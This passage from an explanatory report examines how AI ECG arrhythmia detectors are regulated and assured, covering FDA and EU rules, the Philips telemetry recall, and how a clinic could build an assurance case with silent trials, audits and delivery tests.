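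The clearance also limits DeepRhythmAI to adults, and its rhythm findings to hearts that are not being paced. Qualified professionals must be able to review and confirm its results, which must not be the only basis for a diagnosis. These conditions rule out treating the software as the final reader, though not sending its reports straight to a physician. Neither DeepRhythmAI nor AccurECG is for use in ECG alarm devices, so a hospital that used either one to trigger bedside alarms would be using it outside its clearance.

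### The September 2026 order

On 10 September 2026, the FDA announced an order classifying "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" (*CDRH New*, 2026). The order took effect the next day, but the classification had applied since August 2023 (Blankenship, *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*, 2026). The classification began with Viz HCM, a program that checks twelve-lead ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

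The order does not cover arrhythmia detectors. The FDA's definition of the category specifically excludes software intended to identify or detect arrhythmias. Its special controls are still worth comparing with those for bedside alarms, because they address several of the problems that make benchmark scores unreliable. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* sets them out:

- The test data must come from real patients who represent the intended users, and must be independent of the training data.
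- There must be at least three geographically diverse test sites, none of which supplied training data.
- The test must include enough people from important groups, and enough recordings from different equipment, to estimate performance for each.
- The maker must explain how people decided the correct answers, and justify its performance targets by the risks of follow-up testing.
- The maker must test the software within the system where it will run, and describe how it limits the effects of user error and failed components.
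- The maker must assess whether users might misinterpret the output.
- The label must summarise the tests and their results, name groups for whom the software may work less well, and warn users not to treat the absence of a flag as ruling out the disease.

The Viz HCM summary shows how much more a company can disclose. In 3,196 ECGs, the program found 199 of 291 cases (68.4%) and had a specificity of 99.1%. The FDA also gives a PPV of 13.7% for a population in which 0.2% of people have the disease, so readers can see that about six in seven flags would be wrong. Sensitivity was 75.0% in men and 61.2% in women, and ranged from 57.5% to 73.9% across the three hospitals. (The summary describes the specificity as high enough to address the risk of false negatives, probably by mistake, since false negatives depend on sensitivity.)

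The controls still leave room for judgement. Two of the test hospitals were in the Boston area and the third was in nearby Salem, so they only loosely fit the term "geographically diverse". For most patients, a single cardiologist decided the correct answer. The researchers also excluded ECGs with a pacemaker or a corrupted lead, so the test provides little evidence about performance on poor signals.

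Even so, if the FDA applied these controls to arrhythmia alarms, a maker would have to show results from at least three new hospitals, broken down by patient group and equipment. A hospital would learn more from these than from results on two old databases.

### Updates approved in advance

Normally, a company that makes a significant change to a cleared device has to submit the device to the FDA again. This requirement suits hardware better than software that a company wants to retrain every few months. In 2022, Congress allowed companies to include a predetermined change control plan in their original submission. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

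For example, the maker of an AF detector might plan to retrain it for a new patch. The plan could specify how many new patients to test, who would label their recordings, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and PPV. The company would not release an update that missed either minimum. Adding VT detection would change the intended use, so the company would probably need a new clearance.

As with alarm thresholds, the more updates a company tests, the more likely it is that one will pass by chance. If ten updates are all slightly worse than the minimum, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A good plan would limit the number of attempts and require new test data at intervals, so that developers don't tune the software to the same test patients.

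These plans are still uncommon. Innolitics' *Cardiology AI* (2026) counts 97 AI software products for the heart and circulation cleared up to March 2026, eight of which had an authorised plan. Six of the eight analyse ECGs or pulse waves, but most of those look for conditions such as a weak heart or high blood pressure. Only two, both from the US company AliveCor, are for general ECG interpretation.

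### The European rules

The European Union has no direct counterpart to 510(k) clearance. Under its Medical Device Regulation, the maker must assess the clinical evidence for its device, and for all but the lowest-risk devices an independent organisation called a notified body checks that assessment. The maker can use evidence from an equivalent device, but under stricter conditions than in the United States.

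Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the lower of two middle classes. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors vital signs is class IIb if changes in them could put the patient in immediate danger, as with a bedside arrhythmia alarm. Makers must also plan how they will collect evidence after release and regularly update their safety reports.

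The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body, and adds requirements for these systems. Their training and test data must be suitably representative of the people and places where the system will be used, and the system must keep logs and allow human oversight. The data rule could matter most for ECG detectors, because many test sets leave out children, patients with pacemakers and whole regions of the world.

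The Act as adopted applied these requirements to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. A month later, it proposed removing medical devices from the part of the Act that applies the high-risk requirements directly, so they would be regulated mainly under the device rules. Both proposals needed the agreement of the European Parliament and member states, so companies should check the law in force before relying on these dates.

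### The Philips telemetry recall

Philips runs a US service, Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry, that lets doctors monitor patients' hearts at home. A wearable device sends stretches of ECG to the Monitoring Service Application, a program made by the Philips subsidiary Braemar Manufacturing. The program processes the ECG events and passes them to cardiology technicians, who decide what to include in the report and promptly notify the doctor about events that meet agreed criteria.

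From July 2022 to July 2024, some of these events never reached a technician. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) explains that the Secondary Analysis step had been switched off, so the program did not route the events correctly. Doctors received incomplete reports and, in some cases, did not get a notification they should have received.

The missed events included AF, pauses, supraventricular tachycardia, VT and the more serious forms of heart block. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* describes them as "algorithm-identified", which means that software had detected them. The failure came between detecting the events and showing them to a person.

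The FDA knew of reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem. These reports don't prove that the missing information caused the harm, because the patients already had heart problems. They may also leave out patients who had a stroke or collapsed without anyone connecting the event to an incomplete report.

Philips wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, about five months after the end of the affected period. The FDA put the recall in class I, its most serious category. (For devices themselves, class I means the lowest risk.) The recall record gives the quantity affected as about 130,000, presumably patients or prescriptions, and also lists 41,282 customers and one copy of the software.

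No one had to return a device. Doctors could log in to a website to see which of their patients were affected and choose whose recordings, if any, Philips should reprocess. Philips would then send a report of any changes. It did not contact patients, and it did not use its usual urgent notifications for serious events found during reprocessing. A doctor therefore had to request the new report and read it to learn of an episode of VT, which could be more than two years old. The FDA's record lists the recall as open.

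The FDA and Philips describe the cause differently. The FDA recorded it as "Use error", a category it can revise until the recall closes. That category suggests that someone set up or operated the software incorrectly, not that the code was faulty. Philips (2025) calls it a "software configuration issue" and says it found the problem itself by acting quickly on signals from its monitoring of products in use. It also says the service is working normally again and the recall concerns a "limited number" of prescriptions.

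The two descriptions of the cause are compatible, since a person can choose a wrong setting. But the claim of quick action is hard to accept when the problem lasted two years. Calling the cause a use error should not distract from a weakness in the design. If a single setting can stop technicians from seeing VT, the software should warn someone when that setting is off.

A test of the detector's accuracy would not have found the problem. Suppose a detector finds 98% of arrhythmias, but the program fails to pass on 10% of the detector's flags. (The FDA and Philips have not published the real share.) Technicians would see 88% of the arrhythmias (0.98 × 0.90), but a test that ran stored recordings through the detector alone would still measure a sensitivity of 98%.

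Human review did not help either, because the events never appeared on the technicians' screens. Sending software findings straight to physicians might remove one of the handovers where events can be lost this way. But the software would still have to send urgent findings to the right physician, and without technicians, fewer people could notice an unusual drop in the number of those findings.

Philips could have caught the fault with simple checks, such as comparing the number of events the program received each day with the number that reached technicians, or sending test recordings through the whole service. If one event in ten went missing at random, 29 test events would give a 95% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.90²⁹). But a wrong setting might affect only certain kinds of event, so the test recordings would need to include each type of arrhythmia.

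### What makers must do after release

US makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions connected with any cleared ECG detector. They must also keep a quality system for investigating problems, correcting them and approving changes, including changes too small to need a new clearance.

The general duties placed on makers work best when a fault is obvious. If a monitor's screen goes blank, a nurse will notice and can report it. But if a detector misses an episode of AF, the ECG report looks normal and nobody knows there is a fault. The same is true if the detector's PPV drops because a hospital starts using different electrodes, since staff may assume that their patients are having more false alarms. None of these duties requires a maker to publish how often its detector is right in routine use.

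The FDA has been considering whether to ask for more. In September 2025, it invited comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress then told the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance and patient safety after release. Some of those involved think existing powers are enough, while others want new ones. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

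Guidance on measuring accuracy after release would help identify detectors that become less accurate on new patients or equipment. To catch a failure like Philips's, regulators would also have to ask makers to check that the flags reach someone who can act on them.

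## What an assurance case for a monitoring detector would have to show

The Philips recall shows that a clinic that wants to rely on a detector needs evidence about the whole service, from the electrode to the person who acts on a flag. An assurance case sets out that evidence as an argument that others can check.

### How an assurance case works

A safety case is the kind of assurance case that deals with harm. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as evidence plus a clear argument that a system is safe in a particular operating context. The nuclear power, aerospace and rail industries already use safety cases.

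The writer of an assurance case starts with a top claim and divides it into narrower claims until a test result can support each one directly. For example, "the service is safe" is too vague to test, so the narrower claims might include "99% of flags reach a clinician within four hours". The writer states assumptions and limits of use next to the claims that depend on them. A good case also lists what would undermine each claim. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies assurance cases to AI ethics, calls these "weakeners".

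Regulators originally wrote their rules for conventional software, as Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) point out in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*. Engineers can check conventional software against a specification, but a detector learns its behaviour from examples. Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, a six-stage method for assuring machine learning. The developer defines the model's role in the larger system, turns the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, and justifies the data. The developer then justifies the training, tests the model on independent data, and checks that it still meets its requirements once installed.

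*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) sets out an assurance case for an artificial pancreas, and *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* sets out one for software that advises when to take a patient off a ventilator. The ventilator paper concludes that explaining a model's outputs helps but is not enough to show that the model is safe.

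There appears to be no published assurance case for an ECG detector. The nearest example is *Screening of Atrial Fibrillation using Wearable PPG Devices* (Alsuleman, Duncan and Thompson, 2025), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory. It analyses the risks of a hypothetical wristband that uses light to look for AF and helps doctors decide who gets an ECG first. The team interviewed specialists and scored each risk from 1 to 5 for severity and likelihood. One risk was that patients might deliberately disturb the signal to move up the waiting list. The work stopped at the risk analysis, so it contains no test evidence.

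### An example: a home patch service

Suppose a clinic monitors 500 patients at a time, each wearing a single-lead patch for 14 days. The patch sends its signal through the patient's phone to a server, where a detector checks it for the five critical arrhythmias from the DeepRhythmAI study. Clinicians see only what the detector flags. The service and its targets are invented.

The top claim could be that at least 95% of critical arrhythmias that occur while a patient wears the patch are reported to a clinician within four hours, and that the clinic can review every flag.

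The claim covers one model of patch, one version of the software, and adults without pacemakers. It excludes patients whose doctors suspect life-threatening VT, because four hours is far too long for them. The clinic must also tell patients and doctors that a patient may still have an arrhythmia even if nothing is flagged.

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* suggests looking for what could go wrong by working through a list of prompts, such as "omission", "commission", "late" and "incorrect". For the patch, the corresponding failures could be a VT episode that nobody sees, a flag for an arrhythmia that never happened, a flag that arrives after the patient has collapsed, and a flag filed under the wrong patient. NHS Digital recommends involving both clinicians and engineers in this work.

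| Supporting claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flags at least 99% of critical arrhythmias in readable signal | A test with this patch on new patients, from hospitals that supplied no training data | The lower confidence limit is below 99%, or one arrhythmia or patient group does much worse |
| At least 98% of critical arrhythmias occur in readable signal | Patients wear a second recorder at the same time | The quality check often rejects real VT as noise |
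| The clinic gets no more than ten false flags a day | A trial run on the clinic's own patients | More than ten on a typical day, or a growing backlog |
| At least 99% of flags reach a clinician within four hours | Test signals sent from the patch to the clinician's screen | Flags of any one type are repeatedly lost or late |
| Staff would notice a serious decline within a month | A rehearsal in which an engineer deliberately breaks a copy of the service | Nobody notices the fault |

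The three percentages multiply, so the service would deliver 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 96.0%, of critical arrhythmias, with one percentage point to spare. If the developer shows each percentage with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the three conclusions is wrong could be as high as 15%. A stricter case would require about 98.3% confidence in each.

### How many events it takes to show 99% sensitivity

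The calculation for suppressed VT alarms also works for sensitivity. For at least 99% sensitivity with 95% confidence, and n independent events without a miss, it becomes:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The detector must therefore find 299 events without a miss. If it misses one, the test needs 473 events, and if it misses two, the test needs 628. At the stricter 98.3% confidence, the detector must find 408 events without a miss.

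If VT occurs once in 1,000 patient-days, collecting 299 events takes about 299,000 patient-days. That is about 21,400 patients each wearing the patch for two weeks, or 20 months of the clinic's entire workload. The DeepRhythmAI study's 211,010 days of ECG would have been too few.

Even this is optimistic, because episodes from the same patient are not independent. Counting patients instead of episodes is safer. Based on Johnson and colleagues' figures, about 7 in 1,000 patients had VT lasting ten seconds or more, so finding 299 such patients would require monitoring about 42,700 people for a total of roughly 600,000 patient-days.

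A good detector can also fail the test. One with a true sensitivity of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of finding all 299 events. A developer should therefore plan a larger test that allows some misses, and decide in advance how many.

DeepRhythmAI would not meet the 99% target on the published evidence. Johnson and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 97.7% to 99.4% for critical arrhythmias overall, and 94.8% to 100% for VT. Using 97.7% in the patch example brings the total to 94.8%, just short of the top claim. The developer could improve delivery, collect more data or lower the claim. A lower claim may be reasonable, since technicians found only 80.3% of critical arrhythmias, but the clinic should know that the claim is lower.

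Syed and Yasaei had the same difficulty with VT alarms. With about 1,600 labelled alarms, a check that no more than 2% of the suppressed alarms were true almost never passed.

### What can stand in for rare events

Developers can avoid most of the waiting by testing on recordings already known to contain the arrhythmia. Paterson and colleagues accept such enriched samples and recommend that test data over-represent difficult but realistic cases. If one recording in ten contained VT, about 3,000 recordings would include 299 patients with VT.

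Detection rates from an enriched sample apply to new patients only if the VT in the sample is as hard to detect as theirs. Archived VT may be easier to detect, because archives contain only the episodes that a person or an earlier program noticed. Using patients with implanted heart devices would partly solve this problem, because the device detects VT through a wire inside the heart and its log does not depend on the patch signal. But many of these patients have paced rhythms, which the patch service excludes. An enriched sample also cannot show how many false flags the detector will raise in ordinary patients.

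Simulated signals are useful for finding the point at which a detector fails. Paterson and colleagues describe such a test for software that recognises road signs: engineers add artificial fog until accuracy drops below the requirement, then compare that amount with the fog drivers encounter. A developer could similarly add movement noise to VT recordings, but this assumes that the added noise resembles noise in patients' homes. Three hundred noisy versions of VT from ten people also still represent only ten patients, and detecting VT in all ten shows only that sensitivity is at least about 74%, with 95% confidence.

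Pooling data from several hospitals provides real events sooner. Ten hospitals with 30 VT patients each would supply 300, and detecting all 300 would support the 99% claim for the group. For any one hospital, detecting 30 out of 30 would support a claim of only about 90%. Pooling therefore assumes that the detector works about equally well everywhere, which the external tests described earlier give reason to doubt. The developer should report each hospital's result next to the total.

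### Unreadable signal and false flags

A second recorder, with its own electrodes in a different position, can show what the patch missed while its signal was unreadable. Rantula and colleagues had patients wear two recorders at once for a similar comparison. To support the 98% claim, researchers would need 149 critical arrhythmias on the second recorder, all of them in stretches that the patch could read. AF episodes could supply that many fairly quickly, but they would be weak evidence about VT, because a patient in VT may collapse and pull on the electrodes.

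The service should also alert the clinic when a patch has sent no readable signal for several hours. Otherwise the clinician's screen looks the same whether the patch has come off or the patient is healthy.

DeepRhythmAI's rate of 12 false flags per 1,000 patient-days would mean six a day among 500 patients, within the limit of ten. But Johnson and colleagues report an interquartile range of 6 to 74. At 74, the clinic would have 37 false flags a day and the claim would fail, so the clinic needs a figure for its own patients.

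The clinic should also set limits for individual arrhythmias. Kobayashi, Merck and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Delivery of Multiparametric Telemetry Clinical Messages to Mitigate Alarm Fatigue*, report two weeks of alarms from 31 monitored spaces in a Rhode Island emergency department. The PPV was 53% for a severely slow heart rate and 2% for VT. An average of the two would hide how rarely VT alarms were correct.

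### Sending test signals through the whole service

Delivery is much easier to test than sensitivity, because engineers can create as many events as they like. They can connect ten spare patches to an ECG simulator, register them under dummy patient names, and have each send one arrhythmia a day. This gives 300 test events in 30 days, which is enough to support the 99% claim if every one arrives on time. The tests should cover each arrhythmia, nights and weekends, and phones with a poor connection. An event should count as delivered only when a clinician opens it.

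Kobayashi and colleagues built a research system that copied data from 15 bedside monitors in an emergency department. It lost only 0.14% of its data packets, mostly at busy times. But it lost 77 of 5,415 data files (1.4%) to crashes in a year, and three of its 15 computers needed repair or replacement within two years. If a patch service lost 1.4% of its events in this way, that loss alone would defeat the delivery claim, and a detector with 99% sensitivity would deliver at most 97.6% of events.

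The same team staged true and false alarms for six nurses in a simulated unit to test how they responded. Some nurses did not respond to true alarms, and false alarms drew nurses away from tasks they did not promptly resume. Six people are too few to estimate how often either problem occurs, but the method could show whether clinicians notice a flag while doing other work.

A hospital has other ways to catch an alarm that one person misses. A study summarised by PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, simulated dangerously low oxygen on children's wards and identified four safeguards: a second notification, teamwork, monitors visible from outside the room, and staff already at the bedside. A patient at home has no staff nearby, so a second notification matters more. For example, if nobody opens a flag within two hours, the service could send it to another clinician.

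### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on current patients, but clinicians cannot see its output, so it cannot affect care. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants from medical images. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, which is no better than chance. Without the trial, doctors could have received those predictions. The researchers traced the problem partly to differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was blocked and in the image format. After corrections, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

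A silent trial can also uncover faults unrelated to the model's accuracy. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, lists broken data connections and badly chosen study groups. For example, some developers select training patients using information that is not yet available when the model makes its prediction.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted length of stay at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital. Researchers ran it silently on 1,052 paediatric heart admissions over six months and calculated its performance for each month. The same design would suit an ECG detector, because monthly results can reveal a decline that a single average would hide.

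Many silent trials are less thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC or PPV, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what was wrong with the patients.

A three-month silent trial of the patch service would be a good test of workload but a weak test of sensitivity to rare events. It would cover 45,000 patient-days and, at 12 false flags per 1,000 patient-days, produce about 540 false flags, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 8%. It would include only about 45 episodes of VT, so even finding all of them would show that sensitivity is at least about 94%.

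Technicians would keep reading every recording during the trial. The researchers would need a plan for when the hidden detector flags VT that the technicians missed. An independent cardiologist could check those flags each day and contact the patient's doctor if one is real. The trial would then be slightly less silent, since some of the detector's results would reach doctors, but not reporting a probable VT episode would be hard to justify.

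### Staged release and audits of unflagged recordings

After a successful silent trial, the clinic could let clinicians see the flags while technicians still read everything. If the results stay within limits set in advance, technicians could then read only a random fifth of the unflagged recordings, and later one in twenty. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* recommends a randomised trial after prospective testing. The clinic could include one in the staged release by randomly choosing which patients' recordings technicians read in full.

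Reading unflagged recordings is the only direct way to find what the detector misses in routine use. Doing so in the DeepRhythmAI study could have revealed arrhythmias that both readers overlooked.

The clinic handles about 13,000 recordings a year, so checking one in twenty means checking about 650. If the detector missed 3.2 diagnoses per 1,000 patients, as DeepRhythmAI did, the audit would find about two missed diagnoses. At the technicians' rate of 44.3, it would find about 29. An audit of this size can easily distinguish those two rates.

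A monthly audit of 54 recordings would take much longer to reveal a problem with a rare arrhythmia than with a common one. If an update left the detector unable to recognise any VT, and 7 in every 1,000 patients had VT, one month's audit would have only a 32% chance of including a missed case.

Auditors can find more misses by concentrating on recordings that the detector almost flagged, but they must also check some of the others. Suppose 500 of 10,000 unflagged recordings were close to the threshold. Auditors read 250 of these and find five missed arrhythmias, which suggests about ten among all 500. They also read 250 of the other 9,500 and find none. That result is compatible with up to about 113 missed arrhythmias among the 9,500, so most of the uncertainty about the total comes from the recordings that were not close to the threshold.

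The auditors will miss some arrhythmias too. The clinic can measure how often by adding recordings with known arrhythmias to the ones they review, without telling them which they are.

### Detecting decline and switching the detector off

Counting flags is an easy way to detect a large failure. Suppose the clinic normally receives 40 AF flags a week and investigates any week with fewer than 25. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in fewer than 1% of weeks. If half the flags stopped arriving, the count would fall below 25 in about five weeks out of six. If only a tenth stopped arriving, the count would fall that low in about one week in 45. To catch small losses, the service should also compare the flags created with those opened, as Philips could have done.

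Paterson and colleagues distinguish this kind of continuous check from a wider review of whether the safety requirements are still right. They describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly identified a cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The developers had not foreseen this hazard, and they reassessed the original risks after it was discovered during deployment. A similar review of the patch should follow any change in the electrode, the patient group or the treatment guidelines.

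The clinic and the manufacturer should agree in advance who watches each measure and what happens when it crosses a limit. For example:

- If two test signals fail to arrive in one day, technicians read all new recordings until engineers find the fault.
- If an audit finds a missed VT episode, a cardiologist reviews it within a day and technicians check other recent recordings.
- If the manufacturer changes the patch, the detector returns to silent mode on the new model.

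These rules work only if technicians are still available. NHS Digital advises having fail-safes ready, but a clinic that has replaced all its technicians has nothing to switch to.

Switching the detector off can also be more dangerous than leaving it on. If its sensitivity fell from 98.6% to 90%, it would still find more critical arrhythmias than the technicians in the DeepRhythmAI study did. Keeping the detector running and adding technicians would then be safer than replacing it with them. Switching it off completely makes sense when nobody can tell how bad the fault is, or when false flags are delaying the response to real ones.

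There is little evidence on how well such rules work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI after release, found repeated calls for clear ownership, feedback channels and plans for retiring models, but few direct studies of how organisations do these things.

### Reporting standards

A clinic can use a published study in its case only if the paper gives enough detail. Several checklists set out what researchers should report:

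| Checklist | Type of study |
|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Tests of an AI system's diagnostic accuracy |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development and testing of prediction models |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use with real patients and clinicians |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials |

STARD-AI is the most relevant to the detector's accuracy claim. Researchers who follow it describe their datasets, the AI system, how they tested it, and possible bias between patient groups. DECIDE-AI matters more for workload because it covers how people use the system.

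Silent trials have no equivalent guidance yet. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that an international project called CANAIRI is writing it. The project's leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

None of these checklists sets a pass mark. A paper can follow STARD-AI perfectly and report a detector that misses half of all VT.

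### Whether assurance cases become paperwork

Critics of assurance cases worry that companies will write them to win approval, after making all the important decisions. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had become a box-ticking exercise. The people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

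An ECG company could easily make the same mistake, because its staff believe in the product and the person writing the case may be under pressure to finish before a launch. A long document with a neat diagram can also make weak evidence look strong.

MedTech Spectrum's *From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms*, an opinion piece by someone who has worked on safety cases, replies that a safety case is a way of thinking rather than another document for regulators. That may be true of the best safety cases, but outsiders cannot easily check how people at a company think.

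A better reply is to tie each claim to a measurement that could prove it wrong. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations manage AI systems in use, describes projects that keep safety evidence connected to the system's behaviour. In one, monitoring results can trigger an update to the evidence and a new safety evaluation. In the patch example, a lost test signal would count against the delivery claim the same day, regardless of what was written in the document.

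Outsiders can also ask what the assurance case has changed. If work on the case has never delayed a release, narrowed the intended use or led to a redesign, the case is probably only paperwork. The prostate cancer system passes this test because its developers went back to their risk analysis. But one example does not show that assurance cases reduce harm, and Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well AMLAS works in practice.
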